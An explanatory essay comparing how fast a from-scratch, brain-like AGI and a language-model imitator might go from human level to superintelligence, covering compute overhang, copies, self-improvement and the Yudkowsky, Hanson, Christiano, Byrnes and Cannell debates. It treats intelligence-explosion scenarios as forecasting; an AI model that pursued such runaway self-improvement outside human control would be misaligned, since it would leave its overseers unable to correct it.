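# Would an AGI designed from first principles take off faster than one trained to imitate humans?

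## The two routes and the terms of the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a capable human can, including learning new fields by itself. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better and faster than humans at essentially all intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. Estimates of its length range from days to decades, and much of that range comes from disagreement about what kind of machine the first AGI will be. Some researchers expect a new learning algorithm that needs little computing power and works things out for itself. Others expect a system developed from today's large language models, which get most of their ability from human-written text and already use about as much computing power as their makers can afford.

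AGI in this sense is more than a long list of skills. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who expects AGI to come from a new algorithm, gives the example of an AI that writes a business plan, founds the company and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention. He cares less about what such a system knows at the start than about whether it can figure out what it doesn't know.

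### Training, running and compute

Nearly all current AI consists of neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for multiplying and adding them to turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. Running the model, which engineers call inference, does only the multiplying and adding, without changing the weights.

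Both jobs use computing power, or compute, which is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Byrnes, who cites the research group Epoch. A person doing one operation a second would need about fifty million times the age of the universe to do that many. The first stage of training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running one copy afterwards takes far less compute, so the chips that trained a model can run many copies of it.

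### An imitator and a from-scratch learner

An imitator is an AI whose ability comes mainly from training to predict or copy what humans wrote or did. Large language models are the main example. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text, which produces a base model. A base model given the words "I'm cold" may well continue with a remark about putting on a coat. Byrnes (2026) uses this example in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* to show how far copying can go. If the model is connected to tools, the same prediction becomes an action that serves a goal, although the link between cold and coats came from the people who wrote the text.

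A from-scratch, or "intrinsically designed", AGI would get its ability from its own learning and planning algorithm and not from copying human output. A human example is the group of deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy and invented one together, now known as Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes contrasts them with a language model that starts with random weights and has no grammatical text in its training data, which he says would never start producing grammar. Nobody has built a machine that does what the children did for intellectual work in general, though AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, does something similar within a board game.

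An AGI designed from first principles could still learn from people by reading books and asking questions, as children do. But it would not repeat a phrase merely because people tend to use it in that context.

Byrnes's own version is brain-like AGI, a learning algorithm nobody has invented yet that would work on the same principles as the human brain. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining*, a 2025 position paper, instead proposes replacing text prediction with training by reward. The model would start from random weights and train on a curriculum of artificial tasks, so that it learns reasoning separately from knowledge.

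The idea of a sudden rise goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at all such work would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good also thought that building the first such machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, and had already suggested partly random networks and reinforcement methods (Good, 1962). In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised a small-team version called "foom", in which AI goes from unimpressive to ASI within days, weeks or months, usually in one project. Yudkowsky debated the matter with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Large companies with giant data centres later built language models that improved step by step, and the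 small-team story looked refuted to many researchers. Byrnes restated it in 2025 for a machine that is not a language model.

### What "fast" can mean

The simplest measure of a takeoff is calendar time, or wall-clock time. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs this way. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, his slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. The length also depends on where one starts counting. Foom is measured from unimpressive AI, while takeoff, strictly speaking, is measured from human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the sudden version at anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point.

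Researcher effort is a different quantity: how many person-years of work separate two levels of ability. Byrnes guesses that 0 to 30 person-years would take the new kind of AI from its first impressive results to ASI, and contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario built on language models, which on Byrnes's reading puts millions of person-years into the same gap. Yet both foresee a sharp takeoff on the calendar. They can do so because in *AI 2027* most of the workers are AIs, in enormous numbers. Bostrom's book has a rough formula that covers both cases:

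rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by skill, that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given gain takes. The system's rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. That rate can be high because the effort is huge or because the problem is easy, and calendar time alone does not show which. This matters in practice because an outsider might notice a data centre full of AI workers doing millions of person-years of work, whereas thirty person-years would need only a small office.

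Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed measuring takeoff by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for cases where output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Such cases seem to have occurred only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates for such early times are shaky, but a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years.

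A takeoff can count as slow under this test and still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple model in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. If human output holds steady, the economy grows by about 2, 7, 20, 50 and then 100 percent in successive years. It nearly doubles over the first four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet after two years, hardly anyone would have noticed it. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the word "slow" because it means smooth here, and a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time.

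Output is also an indirect measure of how intelligent the machines are, and it can mislead in both directions. When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the test in 2021, Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ended, because regulation and reluctance would hold back every AI too weak to get around them. Hanson, by contrast, modelled an economy of copied human brains running on computers. Its doubling time is on the order of months, but Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the model contains no mind smarter than an existing human. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed" from "impact takeoff speed". The dispute over the two routes is primarily about capabilities.

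### Route, spare compute and self-improvement

How an AI gets its ability, how much compute is idle when it arrives, and whether it then improves itself are separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others. People may still tend to treat the answers as a package because the foom scenario of the 2000s combined them, with a new design that runs on very little hardware and rewrites itself.

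Compute overhang is the amount by which the available compute exceeds what a newly found method needs to reach human level. With a large overhang, whoever finds the method can immediately train a much larger system or run many copies. Byrnes guesses that human-level AGI could be trained from random weights on something like a single gaming graphics card, which would imply an enormous overhang. But a from-scratch design might not start with one. A reply posted under *Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers will have a weak, inefficient version of the new algorithm before they have a good one, and that they would first get serious use out of it on a huge cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

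Systems trained by imitation do not always leave compute scarce either. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its model V3 on the outputs of its reasoning model R1 for about $10,000, not counting the cost of pre-training V3. This copied a level of capability that somebody had already paid to reach, so it is weak evidence about reaching new levels. Running costs provide a better example. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if AI systems matched expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as current systems do, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, without requiring a new kind of machine.

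| | Little compute to spare | Much compute to spare |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch AGI | An early, wasteful version works only on a huge cluster (the reply to *Foom & Doom 1*) | The finished algorithm trains on about one gaming card (Byrnes) |
| Imitator | Pre-training a leading model fills tens or hundreds of thousands of chips (Bengio and colleagues) | Once trained to expert level, it runs as millions of researcher-equivalents (Chan and colleagues) |

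The two right-hand cells describe a surplus in training and a surplus in running. A developer could have a large surplus in running and none in training.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. Byrnes expects this to happen at some point but doesn't think foom depends on it, because on his view an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already have passed the critical stretch. Chan and colleagues think such a loop could arise from current AI development, with systems that grew out of language models and without a new design. Their main concern is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made software improvements accelerate AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. They single out software because a company can put an improved model back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take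 years of manufacturing and construction.

The two routes also overlap in practice. Developers first train today's leading models to imitate humans, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of having the model copy examples. When the rewards are verifiable, a program checks the result, for instance by running the code the model wrote. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as central to improving language models on complex reasoning. Its share of training is not public. Byrnes cites a guess of 20 percent of the compute and allows that the share could be over half, but still credits imitation with most of what the models can do. Neither the compute used nor the amount of information supplied at each stage settles how much that stage contributes to the models' abilities. One commenter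 on the post observed that pre-training supplies endless facts, such as which pastry a certain bakery makes, while reward may change how the model reasons.

A brain-like learner might also end up as a mixture. The reply to *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that developers will add as much imitation to it as they can, because imitation would make an early, less capable version useful well before the algorithm could do useful work alone.

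## How spare computing power could turn a discovery into a jump

The compute overhang is easiest to handle as a ratio:

compute overhang = compute available ÷ compute the new method needs to reach human level

With a ratio of 1, whoever finds the method has just enough compute for a single human-level training run. Below 1, there isn't enough compute for that run, even if the method is sound. With a ratio of 1,000, the developer needs only a thousandth of its compute to reach human level and has the rest to spare as soon as the method works. "Available" could mean the compute used in one developer's largest training run, all the chips that developer uses, or all the AI chips in the world. The largest known training run is a useful measure because a developer has already used that much compute on one model.

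### What a developer could do with the surplus

Spare computing power allows larger training runs and more copies, and it can also make each copy think faster. Whether a larger run makes the system much more capable depends on the method. Byrnes expects it would, and *Foom & Doom 1* lists "more neurons" first among the ways a brain-like algorithm could outdo the brain. He also thinks the copies could merge what they learn.

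Byrnes imagines an ASI that knows nothing about cryptocurrency and spends a day reading about it, fitting in months or years of thinking at human speed. But running each copy faster means running fewer copies on the same hardware. Chips normally process many copies together in a batch, and smaller batches speed up each copy but reduce the total work done. Fast copies may also have to wait for slow experiments, many of which need compute too.

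The larger training run and the copies can take turns on the same chips, which reduces the competition between them. A developer can train for some weeks and then use the chips to run copies of the result.

### Counting in human lifetimes

The human brain gives a rough idea of how much computing an efficient method might need. A commenter under Byrnes's post puts a lifetime of brain activity at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for thirty years. The commenter estimates that this much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030.

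The largest training run with a published estimate is that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch's database, gives it about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest, so larger runs may exist. Dividing one number by the other:

9.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 × 10²³ ≈ 3,100

The compute used to train one language model is equivalent to about 3,100 lifetimes of brain activity. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate training runs grow 3,100-fold in five years. Someone who found a method as compute-efficient as the brain would immediately have the equivalent of those five years of growth.

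The 3,100 figure depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and such estimates vary enormously. In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do what a brain does. His estimates from counting neurons and synapses ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation in a 2020 forecast of AI timelines and called it the "lifetime anchor". Jacob Cannell, an engineer who argues against foom in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, estimates that a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in its lifetime. He raises the range to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ for training on graphics chips (GPUs), largely because they are much slower at fetching numbers from memory than at multiplying them.

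Byrnes's guess is lower than most of these: one gaming card would be enough both to train the system and to run it at human speed. *Foom & Doom 1* also puts the training compute at a thousandth of what went into training language models in 2022. Using GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the reference, that is 2 × 10²² FLOP. A gaming card manages something like 10¹⁴ operations a second, so one card would need about six years. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks, which would require about 170 cards. That is still a tiny installation, and it would let tens of thousands of groups around the world train an ASI with far less compute than any threshold written into law. He bases the guess on his opinions about what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the post.

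| Compute needed for human level | FLOP | Overhang, against the largest known run |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, a thousandth of a 2022 language model | 2 × 10²² | about 47,000 |
| Commenter under Byrnes's post, one brain lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | about 3,100 |
| Carlsmith's central rate over 32 years | 10²⁴ | about 940 |
| Cannell, the equivalent on GPUs | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | about 9 to 940 |

All of these ratios are above 1, even the ones from a critic of foom. But they count only the computation for training and assume that somebody already has the algorithm. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's starting design, and a lifetime of brain activity includes none of that search. Open Philanthropy's report on takeoff speeds, which extends Cotra's framework, shows how much the algorithm matters. Its median guess is that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10³⁶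 FLOP, or about three trillion of the lifetimes above. The report assumes that AGI comes from improving and enlarging existing approaches, and treats better algorithms as reducing the computation needed over time.

Another reason for some caution about the 3,100 figure is that a leading language model learns far more facts, languages and specialisms than any person does in a lifetime, and part of its extra compute went into that breadth. An efficient learner that had to learn as much might also need many lifetimes' worth of training.

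### Why imitators leave little room for a larger run

A developer that has just trained a language model at the limit of its budget has an overhang near 1, because it has spent most of what it could put into a single run. If the model turns out to be human-level, the developer can't pay for the obvious next step, a run a thousand times larger.

Current hardware leaves little room to scale up. The largest AI data centre on record at Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If it ran at 40 percent of peak speed, which is fairly ordinary for training, it would do about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, a little over twice the total for the GPT-6 Astra run.

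Using all of a company's chips would help somewhat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half for research and training and half for serving users. If OpenAI had shut down ChatGPT, stopped all its experiments and somehow joined every chip into one training run, three months would have produced nearly six times the compute of Astra. OpenAI has since planned to triple its yearly spending on compute, so the multiple is probably higher now. To go further, it would need other companies' chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, which on the same assumptions could do about 66 times the Astra run in three months. No single developer controls close to that many chips, and even the world total falls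 far short of a factor of 3,100.

So larger imitators have to wait for construction. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly above the Astra figure, and projects a fifteenfold increase to 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028. It also projects that the 2028 model will have 4.5 times less training data than it could use. Open Philanthropy's report describes the same limit more generally. At first, developers can enlarge their biggest runs quickly by moving a growing share of the world's chips onto them. In the report's simplest model, this early growth is about fivefold a year, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. Once the share can't grow any further, growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year.

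The report concludes that takeoff will be faster if AGI turns out to be easy to train, because the largest training run will then still use only a small share of the world's chips, leaving many more to reallocate. An imitator that reached human level with unexpectedly little computing power would leave a surplus, just as a new algorithm would.

Old models become easier to train as data centres grow. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that the largest data centre of late 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. Repeating that training would just produce another GPT-4, so the spare computing power could yield a jump only if somebody found a method that gets much more out of a run of that size.

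### The copies an imitator leaves room for

Training processes text far faster than any single copy needs to, so the chips that trained an imitator can run many copies of it.

Take a model that learns from 30 trillion words, or pieces of words, in 90 days. These are round numbers for illustration. The chips process about 3.9 million words a second between them. A word costs about three times as much computation in training as in running, since training has to work out the corrections to the weights as well as the output. The same chips could therefore handle about 11.6 million words a second when running the finished model. If one copy reads or writes 50 words a second:

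11.6 million ÷ 50 ≈ 230,000 copies

They need no sleep or weekends, so they work as many hours as nearly a million full-time employees. The size of the model doesn't affect this estimate, because a larger model needs proportionately more computing power both to train and to run. In practice the number may be several times lower, since a model uses a chip less efficiently when writing one word at a time than when training.

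*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the chips made worldwide from 2025 through 2027 could support. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools. With the most capable current models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

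This surplus is growing faster than the stock of chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The human workforce grows far more slowly. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* treats this difference in growth rates as the core of the case for explosive economic growth, provided AI can fully substitute for human workers.

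A brain-like AGI would not obviously do better on this count. If the Astra run took 90 days, its chips sustained about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At the commenter's figure of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per brain, they could run about 400,000 human-speed copies, the same order of magnitude as for the imitator in the example. The number could be higher if Byrnes is right about the gaming card, and he expects enough chips to be available for hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found growth of about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the world's capacity would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents to more than 200 million in two years.

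The two routes therefore differ much more in how far they allow training to be scaled up than in how many copies they allow. This matters because a million copies of a model that can't found a company may still be unable to found one, whereas a larger training run might produce a model that can. But if the copies can do good AI research, they might find the more efficient method themselves.

### Cannell's efficiency argument

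Cannell thinks a foom lasting hours or days is possible but unlikely. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that there isn't enough inefficiency left for one. To become many orders of magnitude more powerful in a short time, a mind would need more chips, better chips or better software.

Yudkowsky claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. Cannell calculates what a millionfold improvement would require. If the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, each one uses about 10⁻¹³ joules. A millionth of that is roughly one electronvolt, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Cannell argues that this is below the practical minimum for a reliable operation that discards information, as nearly all computing does. Reversible computers might get below the minimum,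 but they would be huge, error-prone or restricted in what they can compute. Yudkowsky also argued that chips should need fewer operations than a brain because they can do a billion sequential steps a second, while neurons can do about a hundred. Cannell replies that a chip working strictly one step at a time leaves most of its nearly 100 billion transistors idle, which is why AI hardware has become more parallel.

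The physical argument may be right, but it doesn't settle the size of the overhang. It limits how far future machines can surpass the brain for a given amount of energy, while the overhang depends on how far today's training methods fall short of the brain. A brain close to the physical limits would, if anything, be a better model to copy.

Cannell's argument about software bears more directly on the overhang. He argues that researchers are probably not close to finding a radically better design, because evolution explored nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in distant lineages, and human researchers then arrived at neural networks too. Another commenter under Byrnes's post adds that several newer network designs match the transformer, the design behind most language models, but none substantially beats it. Byrnes would reply that these designs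 are all variations on one kind of learning. He points out that even the transformer and an older design, the LSTM, have different curves of performance against compute, and he expects a really different learning algorithm to differ far more.

Later training runs weaken Cannell's position somewhat. When he wrote, GPT-4 was among the largest models, and he expected human-level AI to need between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The Astra run used about nine times the top of that range. If models like it still fall short of AGI, present methods are less efficient than the brain by Cannell's figures, and a method that matched the brain would arrive with at least nine times the compute it needed. If they count as AGI, training by imitation produced AGI first and used up the compute in doing so.

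Hardware is also less of a limit than when Cannell wrote. He assumed the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could do about 10²⁶ FLOP a day, and supposed that each further level of ability takes ten times the compute. If human level needs 10²⁶ FLOP, a week on all those GPUs would fall just short of reaching one level above human. With 20 million H100-equivalents, a week would be enough to reach two levels above. That would still require control of every chip on Earth, and Cannell estimated that only about a tenth of them were available to rent.

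### Weak versions and late discoveries

A large overhang requires that nobody reaches human level earlier by running a worse version of the same method on more chips. Suppose the first version that works at all would need 10²⁸ FLOP to reach human level, and each round of research cuts that requirement tenfold. If the largest training run uses about 10²⁷ FLOP, the overhang starts at 0.1 and reaches 1 after one round. A rich developer that has been following the work can then train a human-level system, with no computing power to spare. Later rounds still bring large gains, but they come one at a time, at the pace of the research, and no surplus builds up.

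If nobody tries the method on a large cluster until it has shown results on a small one, the same research lowers the requirement to 10²⁴ without anyone noticing, and the first developer to scale the method up has a thousand times the computing power it needs. So the size of the jump depends partly on how willing people are to spend money on methods that don't work well yet.

Cannell's example from video games suggests that programmers quickly learn to use the full capacity of new hardware. Every few years a new console offered several times the computing power of the last one, and programmers such as John Carmack soon found out nearly everything it could do. AI companies also have strong reasons to find out what their hardware can do, and they use a great deal of compute on experiments. The computation equivalent to a lifetime of brain activity now costs less than many academic grants, so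 thousands of groups can test ideas at that scale, and more will be able to each year.

Byrnes has two answers. First, developers of a new method will struggle to get money and attention as long as language models do everything better, so its weak versions may never be run on a large cluster. Second, a gradual rise needs a bottleneck that takes hundreds of person-years to remove and keeps the method from ASI in the meantime, while still letting it do impressive things. Christiano has argued that extra size, speed and copies could make up for weaknesses elsewhere, but Byrnes doesn't see what the remaining bottleneck would be. The first answer seems stronger, at least on compute. The second depends on how much research the new design would need, which is a separate dispute.

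The surplus would be largest if a method that scales well were found late. For example, language models might run short of human text while the number of chips kept growing, and the industry might search for years without finding even a mediocre way for models to learn on their own. If somebody then found one that worked very well, developers could quickly scale it up a hundredfold or more on chips they had already bought for something else. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts a data shortfall in 2028, which would fit the start of this scenario. It is doubtful, though, that nobody would find a mediocre version first, because AI researchers usually do.

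Cannell counts every year without foom as evidence that no vastly better method is within easy reach. That seems right, but chips keep accumulating in the meantime. The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, so a method that would have an overhang of 100 if found in 2026 would have one of 2,500 if found in 2028.

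## The case that a new learning algorithm would go from weak to superhuman within two years

Spare chips would allow a sudden jump in capability only if the new method needed little further research once it started to work. Byrnes thinks it would need very little. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that getting from the first impressive results to ASI would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and between zero and two years of calendar time. Zero would mean that one training run takes the system from a level nobody takes seriously to a level above every human, with the first impressive results and ASI perhaps arriving in the same week.

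The estimate depends heavily on its starting point. Byrnes counts the two years from when the new kind of AI first does something that looks like a step towards AGI, such as helping with AI research, opening up a large commercial opportunity or just being visibly intelligent. Before that he expects a long period of obscurity, and in 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. He compares it to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that most people ignore, though it wins on a few benchmarks and has some enthusiastic followers. He thinks an algorithm with a similar reputation could be less than two years from ASI.

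### The argument step by step

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A fairly simple learning algorithm exists that can learn to do essentially any intellectual work.
2. The human brain runs such an algorithm, and nobody has yet worked out what it is.
3. Language models lack it, and further training and engineering won't give it to them.
4. An AI that doesn't copy people needs nearly all of this algorithm in working order before it can do anything useful that language models can't.
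5. Therefore, by the time such an AI is useful, its developers have already removed whatever could have kept it from becoming superintelligent.

The evidence for a simple core comes from biology. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections, much as a neural network starts from random weights. The genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little to list the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections one by one, so it must specify rules by which the brain grows and learns. Not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain that evolved on the African savannah.

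Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Some come with simulations, but only of toy problems. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory would let somebody write a program that sees, talks, makes scientific discoveries and runs companies. Nobody has written such a program, so at least one important idea about learning is still missing.

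He doesn't defend the premise about language models in the post. He says they will never reach ASI and that everyone will find out quite soon whether he is right.

If a simple core exists, much of the development work that other people expect would be unnecessary. For example, Byrnes expects that nobody will need to develop good software for controlling robots, whereas economists expect human engineers to develop it and researchers who focus on language models expect future AIs to. A person operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control gets much better within hours, and an AGI could do the same.

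A language model becomes useful early because the text it copies already contains human skill. A from-scratch learner can't get skill by copying, so when somebody says something it doesn't understand, it has to notice that and find out what they meant. By the time it can use language and do intellectual work that a language model can't, it can already figure things out for itself, and Byrnes can't think of an obstacle to ASI that wouldn't have stopped it earlier. He compares this to AlphaZero, which he says took a lot of work to bring up to the level of a skilled human and very little more to take far beyond it. If the developers get stuck on a detail, they can consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which should become much easier to use once somebody understands the brain's method in outline.

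The argument is weakest where it moves from "useful" to "nothing left to remove".

An obstacle can also be a matter of degree. An AI might learn in the right way but need a thousand times too much computation, or fail to keep track of projects that last longer than a week. Such a system could be useful and still need years of work.

### Low difficulty or enormous effort

Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, shows how Byrnes and *AI 2027* can both expect a short takeoff. If research divides neatly among the people doing it, the formula gives a simple estimate of time:

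time = person-years of work needed ÷ number of researchers

Fifteen people can do 30 person-years of work in two years. Byrnes finds millions of person-years of work in *AI 2027*, and if the total were 3 million, finishing in two years would take 1.5 million AI researchers. Research effort therefore has to rise sharply in *AI 2027* but not in Byrnes's forecast.

The two-year figure could hold even if Byrnes's estimate of the work is much too low. Suppose going from weak to superhuman takes 3,000 person-years, a hundred times the top of his range. Fifteen people would need two centuries, but a method that had started to produce impressive results might attract 1,500 researchers, who would need two years. In practice they would take longer, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. With that much work to do, a small group would not reach ASI before anyone else noticed.

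Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* relies on a different mechanism, the return an AI gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. He uses the evolution of human ancestors to set a lower bound on that return, and argues that natural selection kept producing smarter brains without needing ever more effort for each gain. He also thinks human brains are inefficient and human institutions even more so, which would leave an AI plenty of room to do AI research better than people do.

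Byrnes thinks self-improvement would only cut a little off the end of an already short period. Poor returns to self-improvement would therefore leave his argument largely unaffected, but they would remove the main mechanism of the 2013 argument.

### One insight or many pieces

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the idea of a simple core in blog posts in 2008 and on stage in 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson rejects the scenario in which a small team with tiny resources finds a big innovation in AI architecture and quickly pulls ahead. His description of it, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), closely fits Byrnes's forecast.

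Hanson objects that ability consists mostly of content, meaning many separate pieces of knowledge and technique. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after the stage debate, he observes that the vast majority of AI researchers spend their time collecting small insights. A small community works on architecture, but its existence hardly shows that architecture brings huge gains. He sees the same pattern in much simpler minds, suggesting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things reliably in a complicated environment.

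He also explains human success by arguing that science required enough people communicating with each other, but no change in the architecture of the brain. Earlier attempts at something similar probably failed because too few people took part. This weakens the inference from rockets to a simple core, since no single brain invented the rocket without the knowledge that millions of people had built up over thousands of years.

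Yudkowsky replied that Hanson would have to show both that intelligence needs content and that there is no general trick for learning or producing it. The cortex looks like a good candidate for such a trick, because a child can learn whatever language and trade its surroundings offer. Many copies of an AI could also make up for some of the missing community and read what humanity has already written.

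Language models provide some evidence for each side. A single design absorbed content from nearly every field without a separate team to build each piece, and Yudkowsky considered GPT-3's generality a refutation of Hanson. But people had already produced that content, so the models' success is good evidence that a general method can absorb knowledge and much weaker evidence that a machine can quickly produce its own.

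Hanson's objection also affects Byrnes's two estimates differently. The research estimate of thirty person-years covers only the developers' work, not what the AI learns for itself. If ability is mostly content but the AI can acquire that content unaided, the research estimate may still hold, but training would take longer.

### Would a worse version come first?

Christiano is now the main critic of the idea that AI will rise suddenly, a role that Astral Codex Ten says he took over from Hanson with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. His basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already have an enormous effect on the world.

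In their debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed mainly about how capable the precursors to a powerful AI would be. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors, but denies that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights must have 95 percent of the ability. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but those prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. Similarly, no one launched a currency with most of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and got a tenth of its transactions.

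His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size after 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. An increase of 0.2 percent in the average therefore turns a shrinking reaction into a growing one. This shows that a smooth improvement in a technology can have an abrupt effect, but it doesn't show that intelligence has a threshold of this kind.

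Yudkowsky's example of a large jump in ability is the one from chimpanzees to humans. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress toward spaceflight. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so if generality is valuable, they will build a crude form of it as early as they can. Yudkowsky thinks the example still shows that a modest addition to a mind's design can open up a vast range of abilities. Both points seem right, since a large jump is possible, but developers who are looking for it may reach the same abilities in several smaller steps.

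A commenter under Byrnes's post makes a related argument from evolution. Natural selection works through small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself. So if the brain depends on, say, twenty separate innovations, an AI with half of them should already do something worthwhile, and finding the rest could take a long time. Another commenter replies that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, yet someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

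Byrnes agrees that early versions will exist and work badly, but he argues that nobody will count them as impressive because language models will do everything these versions can do, only better. This is a fair reply, but it means the interval is short partly because he starts counting only when the new kind of AI stands out from language models. As language models improve, the new AI must do more to stand out, which leaves less distance between that point and ASI. A takeoff measured from a fixed level of ability could be considerably longer.

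### Would somebody have found it already?

Christiano also expects heavy investment to leave few large discoveries unmade. In 2021 he predicted that AGI would arrive in an industry that had spent trillions of dollars on research. Spending on AI research at the time was perhaps $10 billion a year. Rapid progress is easier on a problem that has received little money, as Go had before DeepMind put a large team on it, but Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AGI would still be such a problem.

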